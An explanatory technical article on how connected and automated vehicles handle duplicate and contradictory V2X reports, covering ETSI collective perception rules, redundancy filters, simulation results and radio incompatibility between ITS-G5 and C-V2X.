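# Handling duplicate and contradictory data in cooperative driving by connected and automated vehicles

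## What connected vehicles tell each other, and why their reports overlap and disagree

In cooperative driving, vehicles exchange data by radio and use it when deciding how to move. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself at least in part and exchanges such data with other vehicles or with roadside units, which are fixed radio stations that often have cameras, radar or lidar (laser scanners). Engineers call these radio links V2X, for vehicle-to-everything. The ego vehicle is the vehicle under discussion, the one that receives and merges the data and decides how to move.

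A car's own sensors miss a lot, mostly because other vehicles block their view. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated a highway on which half the vehicles were CAVs. With error-free sensors of 200 m range and no radio, the ego vehicle located only about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m of it. When every CAV broadcast everything it detected, the ego vehicle located about 98%, even at distances of up to 500 m, assuming perfect sensors, perfect positioning and no lost messages. However, an average of about 3.4 CAVs detected and reported each object, so the ego vehicle had to work out which reports described the same one.

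### Three stages of sharing

The industry expects sharing to develop in three stages, usually called Day 1, Day 2 and Day 3 (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*).

On Day 1 a vehicle broadcasts an awareness message with its own position, speed, heading, size and type. Europe calls this the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) and the United States the Basic Safety Message (BSM). Under *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a vehicle sends a CAM at intervals of 100 milliseconds to one second, depending on how its motion changes and how busy the radio channel is. The time stamp marks when the vehicle determined its position, which is slightly before it sends the message. There are two related messages. The decentralized environmental notification message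 (DENM) covers events such as roadworks or a recent accident, and the vulnerable road user (VRU) awareness message (VAM) covers pedestrians or cyclists who have a transmitter.

In Day 1, a road user without a radio sends nothing, and Todisco and colleagues expect most pedestrians and cyclists to remain without one. In Day 2, a vehicle therefore also reports the objects its sensors detect, whether or not those objects have radios. It does this in a cooperative perception message, which is ETSI's Collective Perception Message (CPM) in Europe and the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM) in the United States.

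On Day 3, a vehicle reports what it plans to do. The European message for this is the Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM), which centres on a trajectory, a planned path with times and speeds. ETSI (2024) distinguishes several uses of the message, based on distinctions made by the engineering society SAE. In intent-sharing, a vehicle announces its plan. In agreement-seeking, it asks others to make room or offers to make room itself, and the others accept, refuse or propose something else. Prescriptive messages come from a sender with special permission, such as a rescue service that needs a clear corridor.

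This is the least settled of the three stages. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the American standard. The European one was still in progress in January 2026, when *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) presented a practical implementation. Day 1 messages can already carry plans, though, because the 2026 edition of the CAM has an optional container for the sender's predicted path.

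### What an object report contains

Most duplicates and contradictions arise from Day 2 messages, which describe objects that sensors have detected. ETSI's *Analysis of the Collective Perception Service (CPS)* (2019) defines an object as a mathematical description of something a sensor has detected, including its position, speed and size at one moment. An object list collects these descriptions for a single time stamp. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), the standard for the CPM, requires every object in the message to have an identifier, a measurement time and a position, which the sender gives as an offset from its own position. Speed, acceleration, orientation, size and class are optional. According to Todisco and colleagues, an object in its basic form takes up 13 bytes.

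Every figure for position or motion comes with the sender's estimate of its uncertainty at a 95% confidence level. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations, so a sender whose position estimate has a standard deviation of 1 m transmits a value of 1.96 m. The sender may add correlations, which measure how closely two errors vary together. The receiver can combine the uncertainties and correlations into a covariance matrix, a table that shows how uncertain an estimate is in each direction and how its errors are linked. For a position on the road surface with standard deviations σx and σy and correlation ρ, the matrix has σx² and σy² on its diagonal and ρσxσy in the other two places.

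Class and existence have separate scores. A sender can list several classes for one object with a percentage for each, such as 60 for passenger car and 30 for light truck, as long as the total is no more than 100. The score for existence is a perception quality from 0 to 15, a weighted average that reflects how long the sender has tracked the object, how confident its detector is and how regularly the detector has picked the object up. The detector's confidence is specific to each maker's system, so a 12 from one sender may not mean the same as a 12 from another.

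CPMs convey free space less directly. A CPM can describe the area each of the sender's sensors covers and how confident the sender is of detecting objects there. The receiver then draws lines from the sensor past the edges of each reported object to find the area hidden behind it. The receiver learns nothing about that area unless the sender marks it as one its sensors can still cover. The rest of the covered area, where no object is listed, counts as free with the stated confidence. Because a sender does not include every object it tracks in every message, the receiver has to store earlier reports. If it discards one, it may treat an occupied place as free or miss a hidden area.

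### From sender to driving decision

*Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues, describes perception in a single vehicle as two operations. An encoder turns raw sensor data into features (arrays of numbers inside a neural network), and a decoder turns the features into results such as a list of objects. Vehicles can share raw data, features or results, and the CPM was designed to carry results.

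In early fusion, vehicles exchange raw data, and the ego vehicle runs its encoder and decoder on the combined data. This preserves the most information but requires the most bandwidth and tight synchronisation. In intermediate fusion, vehicles exchange features, which takes less bandwidth, but performance depends on how compatible the features from different vehicles are. In late fusion, each vehicle does all of its own perception and sends only a list of objects, which takes the least bandwidth but loses detail.

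Much recent research favours the intermediate kind, but Mohammadisarab and colleagues note that both ETSI and SAE settled on exchanging objects. In 2019, ETSI had already ruled out broadcasting raw data because of the data rates. When two object lists disagree, the ego vehicle therefore cannot check the senders' camera images. It has only the numbers in the lists and what each sender stated about their accuracy.

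With late fusion, the data take roughly this route:

1. A sender detects objects with its own sensors and keeps a list of them.
2. It picks the objects worth sending, signs the message and broadcasts it.
3. The ego vehicle verifies the signature and decodes the message, whose format may differ from that of the next one.
4. It aligns the reports, shifting them to a common moment and a common coordinate system.
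5. It associates them, which means deciding which reports describe the same real object.
6. It fuses each group of reports into one estimate.
7. It looks for contradictions and settles those that it can.
8. Its planning software chooses a path and a speed.

Real systems mix steps 5 to 7, because a contradiction may show up as a report that fits no group. Between messages, the ego vehicle has to predict how every tracked object moves, add new objects, and drop those that new measurements no longer support.

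### A junction with a hidden side road

Suppose the ego vehicle is 60 m from a junction and is travelling at 50 km/h. Its sensors have no view into the side road. Three senders report on that road:

- Car A reports a car 30 m from the junction, with a standard deviation of 1 m.
- Car B reports a car 34 m from the junction, also with a standard deviation of 1 m.
- Roadside unit R, whose sensor covers the place, reports it free.

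At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the ego vehicle will be at the junction in 4.3 seconds.

At the 95% level, A's report puts the car between 28.04 and 31.96 m from the junction and B's puts it between 32.04 and 35.96 m. The ranges are 8 cm apart, which suggests two cars but doesn't prove it, since ordinary errors occasionally push two reports of one car this far apart. R's report conflicts with A's and B's whether there is one car or two.

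### Four sources of duplicates

If A and B have detected the same car, they produce the most familiar kind of duplicate, in which several senders report one object at about the same time. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (Lyu, Noor-A-Rahim and colleagues, 2025) calls this spatial redundancy. It grows with traffic density and with the penetration rate, the share of vehicles equipped to send and receive. In a jam, dozens of vehicles may detect nearly the same set of neighbours.

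A sender also reports the same object repeatedly. A second report of a parked van, half a second after the first, adds little. Lyu and colleagues call this temporal redundancy. Repeats are normally easy to recognise, because the sender keeps the same identifier for an object for as long as it tracks it. But vehicles change the pseudonym under which they transmit to protect privacy, and after each change ETSI requires the sender to give all its objects new identifiers and report them as newly detected. For a moment, one sensor's view of a car can look like the views of two senders.

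Some objects also report themselves. If the car on the side road has a transmitter, the ego vehicle may receive that car's awareness message as well as the object reports from A and B. These duplicates are useful because their errors come from different sources. The car's reported position depends on its own satellite receiver, while A's report depends on A's sensors and satellite receiver.

Finally, a station can pass on what it has received. ETSI forbids this for CAMs, which travel only one hop, but allows it for object reports. It describes roadside units that forward CPMs, or aggregate the contents of received messages in a new one, so that vehicles on opposite approaches to a junction learn of each other sooner. A vehicle may also pass on received data less visibly, by storing received objects in the same database as its own detections and drawing on that database when it composes its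 next CPM. The standard allows each object to be linked to the sensors that measured it, but these links are optional. If B had no view of the side road and was only repeating A, the ego vehicle would count one observation as two, and B's position and stated accuracy might not reveal this.

Some duplication is useful because it makes up for lost messages. In the simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, only about 35% of messages arrived over a distance of 500 m, yet the ego vehicle's awareness at that distance fell by only about 8%. Vehicles in the simulation sent a round of messages every 100 milliseconds. If three senders report an object and losses are independent, the chance that at least one report arrives in each round is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. Independent reports also make the estimate of an object's position more precise, and they are the only remote check on a bad report. ETSI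 therefore relies on having enough independent, intact sources to expose manipulated or corrupted data.

Forwarded copies help only with the first of these. Too many duplicates of any kind fill the radio channel and delay important messages, and Lyu and colleagues point out that receiving every report unfiltered may also overwhelm a human driver.

### What reports disagree about, and why

Two reports that differ do not necessarily contradict each other. A contradiction, properly speaking, is a set of reports that cannot all be true given the accuracy that each one states. If A and B had each stated a standard deviation of 3 m, 30 m and 34 m would be in good agreement. Contradictions can concern six different things:

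| Disagreement about | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | One sender lists a cyclist; another with a clear view of the same place does not |
| Position | A puts the car at 30 m, B at 34 m |
| Motion | One sender reports a car as stationary, another reports it at 30 km/h |
| Class | One sender reports a motorcycle, another a bicycle |
| Free space | R reports a stretch of road free where A reports a car |
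| Intention | A car signals right while its predicted path runs straight on |

A report of free space is stronger evidence that a place is empty than an object's absence from a list. An object may be missing only because the sender left it out, for example because its perception quality was too low to qualify. When a sender reports free space, it states that it covers the place and detects nothing there. Some disagreements over existence arise only because senders count objects differently. The CPM allows a sender to report a group of pedestrians as a single object, so one sender may list one object where another lists five.

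Sensor noise causes many of the differences between reports, and it grows with distance. Mohammadisarab and colleagues modelled sensors whose position error (standard deviation) at 100 m was 10 cm for good ones and about 5 m for poor ones. With the poor sensors and no other source of error, the share of vehicles that the ego vehicle located correctly fell from 98% to around 75%. Noise should not lead to contradictions unless senders understate it.

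Satellite positioning is a likely cause. A sender gives each object's position relative to itself, and the ego vehicle adds the sender's own position to place the object on the map. Any error in the sender's position therefore shifts every object in the message by the same amount in the same direction. Mohammadisarab and colleagues assumed an error with a standard deviation of 2 m. If A's and B's figures of 1 m cover only their sensors, and each car's own position has this additional error, the gap between their reports of one car would have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 4 + 4), or about 3.2 m, and a gap of 4 m would be unremarkable. An error in the sender's heading can also displace objects, and the displacement grows with range. One degree moves an object 100 m away by 1.7 m.

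Delay has much the same effect on moving objects. A car at 36 km/h covers 4 m in 0.4 seconds, so if A and B measure its position 0.4 seconds apart, their reports could differ by 4 m and both be exactly right. Time stamps let the receiver correct for this by moving each report forward to the present, but the receiver has to assume what the object did in the meantime. If the ego vehicle assumes constant speed and the car has been braking at 4 m/s² for a second, the predicted position is off by 2 m.

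A vehicle whose view is blocked usually just sends no report of the hidden area, which is harmless if the receiver recognises that the area was hidden. For example, a car stuck behind a lorry sends no report of the side road, and a receiver that works out what the lorry hides will not take the missing report as evidence that the side road is empty. The danger arises when the receiver cannot work out what was hidden. If a van stands between R's sensor and the reported car, and the ego vehicle has no report of the van, it will read the hidden stretch as free, even if R's sensor is working perfectly.

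Other contradictions come from faults. A knock can leave a camera pointing slightly the wrong way, a clock can drift, and a detector can mistake a reflection for a car. These faults are harder to handle than noise because the sender's stated accuracy does not account for them.

Messages about intentions have their own sources of error. ETSI lists the learner driver who sets the wrong signal, the driver who forgets to signal, and the one who swerves around a pothole. A plan may also be true when a vehicle sends it and obsolete a second later, so a car that departs from its announced trajectory has not necessarily sent a false message. The ego vehicle can still compare the plan with the car's subsequent awareness messages, which ETSI even treats as an implicit acknowledgement that a vehicle is carrying out an agreed manoeuvre.

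Reports can also disagree because a sender is lying. Senders sign their messages, and the receiver discards any whose content goes beyond the permissions in the sender's certificate. The signature proves that the sender holds a valid certificate and that nobody altered the message on the way, but not that the content is true. A hacked vehicle can sign a report of a car that does not exist, which makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily at the junction. A hacked roadside unit can sign a report that the side road is empty when a car is there, which may send the ego vehicle into that car's path.

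## Choosing what to send, so that the radio channel is not filled with duplicates

When duplicates fill the radio channel, messages collide and receivers lose reports at random, possibly including the only report of a pedestrian.

European senders shorten their lists of detected objects in two steps. Default rules determine when to report an object again, and an optional step then drops objects whose report would give others little new information. Vehicles that follow the American standard report every object they detect, according to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) in *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing*.

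### The default rules

Under ETSI's 2023 standard, a sender reviews its object list every 100 milliseconds to one second. An object is a candidate for sending only if its perception quality, an existence score from 0 to 15, is above 3. The remaining criteria depend on the object's most likely class.

In the standard, Type A objects are pedestrians, cyclists, animals, groups of road users and anything classed as "other". The sender reports a Type A object at the first review after detecting it. After that, reporting depends only on elapsed time, not on speed. Once any Type A object has gone 500 milliseconds without a report, the sender should report all of them together.

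Motor vehicles, including motorcycles, make up Type B. The sender reports a new one at once. It reports a known one again as soon as any of these conditions holds, measured against its own last report of that object:

- The position has changed by more than 4 m.
- The speed has changed by more than 0.5 m/s.
- The direction of travel has changed by at least 4 degrees.
- One second has passed.

These thresholds match the ones that trigger a vehicle's own awareness message. Delooz, Willecke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Analysis and Evaluation of Information Redundancy Mitigation for V2X Collective Perception* that a sender was meant to report a car without a radio about as often as that car would report itself if it had one. With a review every 100 milliseconds, a car at a steady 50 km/h qualifies to be reported at every third review. A parked car qualifies once a second, and a car that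 brakes harder than 5 m/s² qualifies at every review.

When the selected objects do not fit into one message, the sender splits them over several and puts the most urgent first. It scores each object from 0 to 1 on perception quality, change in position, change in speed, change in direction and time since the last report, and ranks the objects by the sum of these five scores. The sum affects only the order, and every selected object is still sent.

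All the Type B conditions compare an object with the sender's own last report of it, so ten vehicles that see the same car will all report it. The conditions are also sensitive to noise. Lyu, Pesch and O'Driscoll (2026) point out in *The Value of Disagreement* that a poorly tracked object can cross the thresholds repeatedly, so the worst estimates take up space that better ones need. For example, if a sender's speed estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 m/s, two estimates for a car at constant speed will differ by more than 0.5 m/s nearly a third of the time.

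### How much traffic the rules produce

Thandavarayan and colleagues simulated an early version of these rules, and a survey by Lyu and colleagues summarises the results. Each vehicle sent 9.6 to 9.8 CPMs a second on a highway, close to the maximum of ten, and about six in a city. Most of the messages listed few objects. On the highway, 50% to 60% listed four or fewer, and in the city about half listed just one.

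Small messages waste channel capacity because each one carries a large fixed overhead. With the sizes that Todisco and colleagues use, a typical CPM needs 137 bytes for headers, sender data and security data, plus 13 bytes for each object. Ten messages with one car each therefore take 1,500 bytes, while one message with ten cars takes 267. To combine objects into fewer messages, Thandavarayan and colleagues proposed that senders look ahead, which the 2023 standard allows. The sender predicts where each Type B object will be at the next review and includes it now if it will be due then. As a result, some reviews produce no message.

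Xhoxhi and Schiegg estimated how much radio spectrum the messages would need, and the survey reproduces their figures, in MHz:

| Setting | CAMs, no optional fields | CPMs, no optional fields | CPMs, fields suggested by industry experts | CPMs, all optional fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 1.49 | 5.77 | 11.55 | 19.25 |
| Highway | 3.85 | 11.76 | 23.53 | 53.48 |

The survey compares these with an allocation of 10 MHz. Highway CPMs would exceed it even without optional fields, and would need more than five times as much with all the optional fields included. The increase comes mainly from the optional covariance data. Receivers need these data to merge duplicates well, so leaving them out to save space makes reports harder to combine.

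These estimates depend heavily on how many objects a vehicle detects, and most simulations assume ideal sensors. Andreani and colleagues, also covered in the survey, used recordings of real automated cars and found that messages are much smaller under realistic detection. Xhoxhi and Schiegg, however, criticise other studies for assuming messages that are too small, such as a median of 200 bytes.

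Duplicates account for much of the traffic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) modelled a highway mathematically in *Data Redundancy Mitigation in V2X Based Collective Perceptions* and found that redundant transmissions could reach about 6.5 times what was needed. They proposed that each vehicle report an object with a probability it calculates from the traffic density, the penetration rate and the shape of the road, without needing to listen to other vehicles. This cut communication by up to 60%, while the share of tracked objects that at least one vehicle reported stayed at the required level.

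Processing at the receiver is a bottleneck as well as the radio channel. According to *Frugal Collective Perception* (2026), the receiver has to process reports before they are out of date, so even a message that arrives safely can be processed too late to be useful.

### Eight ways to score an object

The optional step applies when a sender's radio system can use several channels and sets a limit on the data it may transmit. If the objects that passed the default rules exceed the limit, the sender should leave out those with the lowest value of information. ETSI does not prescribe how to calculate this value, but an annex describes eight possible methods, which senders may combine.

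All eight depend on what the sender has received from others in the last two seconds. A received report counts only if the sender is more than 50% confident that it describes the object its own sensors see, judging by how far the two estimates of position and motion overlap. ETSI also suggests that a sender should not omit an object more than ten times in a row. This limit is about one second if the sender reviews its objects ten times a second, but ten seconds if it reviews them once a second.

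The 50% condition affects which contradictory reports are sent. At the junction, car B has measured the car in the side road at 34 m and has received A's report of 30 m, both with a standard deviation of 1 m. If B measures overlap as the area that the two bell curves share, it finds only about 5%. B therefore treats A's report as describing another car and sends its own, so the ego vehicle receives both. If B had measured 31 m, the overlap would have been 62%, and B might have dropped its report as a duplicate. Sharp disagreements about position thus tend to get through, provided the senders state their accuracy correctly. Disagreements about class may not, because two vehicles can agree on an object's position and motion while one classifies it as a motorcycle and the other as a bicycle.

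The simplest method, which is frequency-based, gives an object a lower value the more CPMs the sender has received about it. It ignores the quality of those reports, and Delooz and colleagues note that a few inaccurate ones can prevent a more precise one from being sent. It also ignores their timing. If B receives several reports in a fraction of a second and the car then brakes, the count stays high and B gives its own report of the braking a low value.

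Self-announcement also counts messages, but it counts those the object itself transmits, because a car that broadcasts its own position needs less reporting from others. However, B may receive that car's messages while the ego vehicle, behind a building, does not. The car may also be wrong about its own position, and a roadside unit with a fixed, calibrated sensor could have corrected it.

The dynamics-based method bases an object's value on how far it has moved since the sender last received a CPM about it, and optionally on how much its speed has changed. This suits moving traffic. But a pedestrian waiting at the kerb gets a low value after one report, even though a car that comes into range a second later has not received that report. The method also needs accurate positions. If two senders' estimates differ by several metres, a parked car appears to have moved, and both senders keep reporting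 it.

Two methods use the positions of the other vehicles reporting an object. The distance-based method gives the object a low value if even the farthest of them is close to the sender, assuming that neighbours see the same things. But neighbours can have quite different views. If a lorry partly blocks vehicle A's view of a car that vehicle B, 20 m away, sees in full, B may still leave the car out of its messages because A has already reported it. The angle-based method gives an object a low value if every vehicle reporting it sees it from much the same side. This preserves views from different sides, but it treats a sensor 10 m from the object and another 100 m farther back in the same direction as equivalent, so the nearer sensor's report may be the one left out.

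Classification confidence and perception quality work the same way. The sender subtracts the highest score anyone else has reported for an object from its own, and a small or negative difference means that sending the object has a low value. In principle, the best-placed vehicle then does the reporting. But scores are not comparable between manufacturers, so a car with an overconfident detector can stop a car with a better detector from reporting. Classification confidence has another weakness, because a sender may be very sure that an object is a cyclist but much less sure where the cyclist is.

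The utility-based method is the most ambitious. The sender estimates what each nearby vehicle already knows about the object and how much a new report would add, and takes the highest result. ETSI suggests measuring the gain by relative entropy. For a position along a road, let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the receiver's present estimate, and μ₁ and σ₁ those of its estimate after the report. The gain is then

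ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

If the report leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces its standard deviation from 3 m to 1 m, the gain is about 0.65. If the receiver already had a standard deviation of 1 m, the gain is zero. The calculation is therefore only as accurate as the sender's guess about what the receiver already knows. Delooz and colleagues regard that guess as complex and computationally demanding, because it depends on which messages the receiver got and how its software merges them. If the sender overestimates what the receiver knows, it leaves out an object that the receiver needed.

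### Four filters compared

Delooz and colleagues tested four of these ideas as they stood in 2019, when they were yes-or-no filters rather than scores. Their simulation used a traffic model of the German city of Ingolstadt, with between 10% and 100% of vehicles equipped. Each equipped vehicle had two radars, one with a narrow beam reaching 160 m ahead and one reaching 80 m in most other directions. Buildings and other vehicles blocked the view, but vehicles measured everything they saw without error. The study therefore left out the confidence-based and entropy-based filters, which make little sense without measurement errors.

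With every vehicle equipped and no filter, a vehicle typically received 8.5 times as many updates about an object as the thresholds for awareness messages call for, and more than 25 times as many for some objects. The filters reduced the load on the channel a great deal:

- The dynamics-based filter cut the share of time for which the channel was busy by 75% to 80%, with little difference between its settings.
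- The distance-based filter left the channel busy about 20% of the time when it silenced vehicles within 25 m of another reporter, and 3.5% of the time when it silenced those within 200 m.
- The frequency-based filter had almost no effect when it allowed 15 reports a second, and it left the channel nearly empty when it allowed one.
- With self-announcement, the channel was busy about 14.5% of the time at 75% penetration. At 100% this fell to about 3%, because every vehicle was then reporting itself.

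The share of objects within 500 m that a vehicle knew about hardly changed, and was above 95% at 50% penetration whichever filter was on.

To compare the filters, the team multiplied three quantities: the share of the channel left free, the share of objects known, and a redundancy value that is near 0 with no updates, 0.5 with as many as needed, and close to 1 with four times as many. They acknowledge that their choice of redundancy value is subjective. Unfiltered sending scored 0.77 at 50% penetration but 0.62 at 100%, where the dynamics-based filter scored about 0.875. The distance-based filter with a 50 m radius was among the best from 25% penetration upwards. The settings that let only one vehicle report each object were among the worst. At 25% penetration or below, filtering was unnecessary.

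These simulations are good evidence that filters save radio capacity, but much weaker evidence that they are safe. Every simulated measurement was perfect, so it never mattered which of several reports a filter removed, and vehicles never matched a received object to the wrong one of their own. Most of the failures described above therefore could not occur. The awareness figure also counts an object as known even if the vehicle's only report of it is imprecise or old.

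Delooz and colleagues suggest combining the filters, though they did not test this. A sender would first apply the default rules and then count how many nearby stations had recently reported the object. If enough had, it would add its own report only if its confidence matched that of the best existing ones. They also advise against switching filters on whenever the channel load passes a fixed level, because all vehicles would cut back together, the load would drop, and all would send more again. They suggest that a sender instead filter when its share of the channel is too small for its messages.

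### Making value the main rule

Under the 2023 standard, senders first select objects using thresholds for movement and time, and use value only to remove objects from that list. Todisco and colleagues describe an early-2026 draft revision in which senders would give priority to the objects with the highest value, and the number they include would depend on the available radio capacity.

They then tested a ranking of this kind on 5G sidelink, which lets vehicles transmit to each other without a base station. The object counts came from Cirrus, a dataset recorded by a car with a camera and two lidars on highways and city streets in Palo Alto, California. The simulated highway had six lanes and 150 vehicles per kilometre, all equipped and using a 20 MHz channel that carried nothing else.

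In the baseline, vehicles sent every detected object every 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds. In a second strategy, they included each object with a probability of 50%. In the third, they ranked objects by value every 200 milliseconds and filled a packet of at most 400 bytes. An object's value fell linearly with its distance from the vehicle that detected it, reaching zero at 50 m. With the sizes given, a packet holds about 20 objects, or about 8 when it also carries the sender's full security certificate, which happens once a second.

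The team measured how much of the total value reached receivers at each distance, compared with an ideal in which every object arrived every 100 milliseconds. Sending everything at that rate delivered the most value close to the sender, but the packets were large, the channel was crowded, and delivery fell quickly with distance. The ranked strategy delivered less at short range but did better farther away. It also made long gaps between received messages less likely. Dropping objects at random reduced the load too, but it lost valuable objects.

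The simulation covers traffic on the channel but provides little evidence about duplicates, because all the vehicles replay one recording from different starting points, so the objects that two neighbours report do not correspond to the same things on the road. A score that depends only on distance from the sender would also work poorly at the junction, because a car 60 m from A would have a value of zero even if it were about to pull out in front of the ego vehicle. The team say that the definition of value needs further work to reflect accuracy, timeliness and relevance to the receivers.

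Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accuracy and relevance* that the present rules have become too complicated, with one layer selecting what to include and several others then removing some of it. After discussions with the ETSI working group, they propose a single function that scores every object, based at least on how accurately the sender has measured it and how much the information matters to nearby stations. They tested two candidate functions and found that both ranked objects better than the current rules did. ETSI had still not specified a function by November 2026.

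Both candidates require the sender to keep two estimates of each object, one based only on the sender's own sensors and one based only on radio messages. The second estimate represents what nearby vehicles can know. An object has a high value when the first estimate is precise and the second is imprecise.

The candidate measures differ when the two estimates are equally precise but put the object in different places. The first, expected covariance divergence, compares only the uncertainties, so it gives this object the same low value as one whose position is undisputed. The second, the relative entropy that ETSI mentions, also includes the squared distance between the two positions, divided by the variance of the radio estimate. For a distance of 4 m, this ratio is 64 when the standard deviation of the radio estimate is 0.5 m, 16 when it is 1 m and 1 when it is 4 m. The same disagreement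 can therefore leave no room for other objects in the message or have little effect on what is sent.

In *The Value of Disagreement*, Lyu and colleagues replace that ratio with a measure that cannot exceed 1. The measure is 1 minus the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when two probability distributions coincide and approaches 0 as they separate. For two estimates 4 m apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the coefficient is e⁻², or about 0.14, so the disagreement adds 0.86 to the score.

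They illustrate this with an example of their own, in which a sender has room to report two of three objects. The first is a pedestrian whom the sender's sensors and the radio reports place at different positions across the road. The second is an object that the sender sees well and the radio reports describe poorly, and the third is of middling interest. Under expected covariance divergence, the pedestrian scores 0.06 and is left out. Under relative entropy, the pedestrian is also left out, with a score of 0.65 against 0.66 for a competing object. Under the new function, the pedestrian is included, with 0.32 against 0.29. These margins are narrow and the example is constructed, but the new function also gave the lowest total error at the receivers in controlled simulations with limited message space.

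The same authors analysed a data set based on recorded traffic and found such disagreements in only 0.4% to 0.5% of object states. They assumed identical sensors in every vehicle and a perfect radio channel, so the share in real traffic is probably higher. They also caution that a disagreement does not show which estimate is wrong. A sender with a misaligned camera would disagree with all the others, and a function that rewarded disagreement without limit would make it broadcast its errors first.

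Ranking objects within each message does not ensure that the most valuable objects across all vehicles are sent. Current European congestion control tends to give every vehicle an equal share of the channel, which each fills from the top of its own list. A vehicle on a quiet street may then send five objects of little interest, while one at a busy junction has to drop some of its eighteen important ones. *Quality over Quantity* (Lyu, Schiegg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each vehicle also apply a minimum value, which rises when its objects do not fit into its share and falls when there is room to spare. In simulations this delivered more value overall, with the largest gains when vehicles had very different things to report. The 2023 standard already has a related rule for a single sender. If its objects are all of similar value, it sends messages less often. If their values differ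 widely, it keeps sending often and leaves out the least valuable.

Even if a sender could measure novelty perfectly, it could still send information that receivers do not need to drive. *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (2026) points out that an object nobody else has reported may be irrelevant to every vehicle in range, for example because it is behind all of them and driving away. Filtering also removes some of the duplicates that, as *The Search for Relevance* (2025) notes, help receivers cross-check their own data.

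### When the sender heard it and the receiver did not

Every method that gives less weight to an object because others have reported it relies on the assumption that the receivers also got the messages the sender received. Huang and colleagues called this assumption unreliable in 2020, because vehicles lose many packets in dense traffic, often when two senders that cannot detect each other's signals transmit at once.

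At the junction, suppose B receives A's report of the car in the side road and therefore leaves the car out of its next message. If the ego vehicle misses A's message but receives B's, it has a fresh message from a vehicle with a clear view of the side road, and that message lists no car there. If each sender's messages reach the ego vehicle 80% of the time and losses are independent, B's omission raises the chance that the ego vehicle receives no report of the car in a given round from 4% to 20%.

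Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used simulation to measure how often content-selection errors occur, in which a message arrives but lacks a relevant object that the sender has detected and the receiver does not have. They simulated a street grid of 2 km by 2 km with 750 objects per square kilometre. Each vehicle detected about 20 objects, and 40 objects within 400 m were relevant to its driving. Vehicles sent a message every 100 milliseconds and left out any object they estimated their receivers already had. In the "hard" version, a vehicle assumed that all its receivers had also received everything it had received, as ETSI's methods do. In the "soft" version, it estimated the probability of this from the distance between the vehicles and the load on the channel.

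With the hard assumption, up to 15% of messages contained such an error, and with the soft estimate fewer than 5% did. In heavy traffic, however, the soft estimate left receivers worse informed. Vehicles were less sure what receivers had, so they repeated each other's reports with a probability of up to 60%, against less than 20% with the hard assumption. The receiver already had 80% of the repeated objects. The extra traffic triggered congestion control, which discarded up to twice as many whole messages.

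The hard assumption did well because vehicles made up for each other's omissions. In more than half of the cases, another vehicle that had detected the missing object soon sent it in a message that got through. Vehicles also made up for each other's mistakes about which objects were relevant. When 40% of these judgments were wrong, about 30% of messages lacked something important, but with more than 300 vehicles in the area, receivers still ended up with nearly as many relevant objects as they would have had without the mistakes. When 80% were wrong, vehicles could no longer make up for them.

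These are averages, and they depend on several vehicles having detected the same object. With few vehicles on the road, other vehicles almost never corrected errors about relevance. In the simulation, a vehicle's chance of detecting an object depended only on the distance between them, so buildings never hid objects. On a real side road between buildings, only one or two vehicles may detect an object that half a dozen would detect in the simulation. If A's message is lost and B has dropped its report, there may be no third vehicle to send it.

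## Reading messages from incompatible systems

A message can reach the ego vehicle's antenna intact and still be useless or misleading. If the vehicle lacks the right radio or its software does not support the format, it cannot use the report. Misinterpreting a message that was decoded correctly is worse, because a false position or accuracy value then enters the fused picture without being flagged as wrong.

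### Radios that cannot hear each other

Two families of direct radio use the band around 5.9 GHz. One derives from Wi-Fi, and its original standard, IEEE 802.11p, is the basis of ITS-G5 in Europe and DSRC (dedicated short-range communications) in the United States. The other is cellular V2X (C-V2X), from 3GPP, the mobile network standards body. It has an older version, LTE-V2X, and a newer one, 5G NR-V2X.

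An ITS-G5 radio listens to the channel and transmits when the channel is quiet. A car that sends regular messages over 5G NR-V2X reserves slots in a common time grid for its next several transmissions, as Todisco and colleagues explain. The signals also differ, so a receiver built only for one system cannot decode the other. A car that has only LTE-V2X cannot decode NR-V2X either, because 3GPP redesigned the C-V2X radio for 5G. In the Wi-Fi family, which includes ITS-G5, 802.11bd (2023) still works with the older 802.11p.

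Radios that cannot decode each other's messages can still interfere on a shared channel. 5GAA (2024), an industry association that promotes C-V2X, therefore wants European carmakers to agree which radio uses which channel. Regulators have not settled this. EU rules favour no technology, and CEPT (2025), the association of European postal and telecommunications administrations, regards coexistence between rival road radios as outside its remit. The European Commission (2026) has since allowed road radios to combine two 10 MHz channels into one 20 MHz channel, but this does not help ITS-G5 and C-V2X radios decode each other's messages. Carmakers have sold more than 2 million cars with ITS-G5 in Europe, and cars from a newcomer that fits only C-V2X cannot exchange messages directly with any of them.

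The United States has chosen C-V2X. The *Second Report and Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American radio regulator, sets out the technical rules for moving from DSRC to C-V2X in the 30 MHz reserved for road safety. Existing licensees may run DSRC roadside units until 14 December 2026, after which the FCC will delete the units from their licences (FCC, 2025). China has also chosen C-V2X alone, and in both countries it is still uncertain whether LTE or 5G will prevail. According to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Atlanta has the first American "Day One Deployment District", and China's crash-test rating programme is exploring warnings triggered by C-V2X for 2027.

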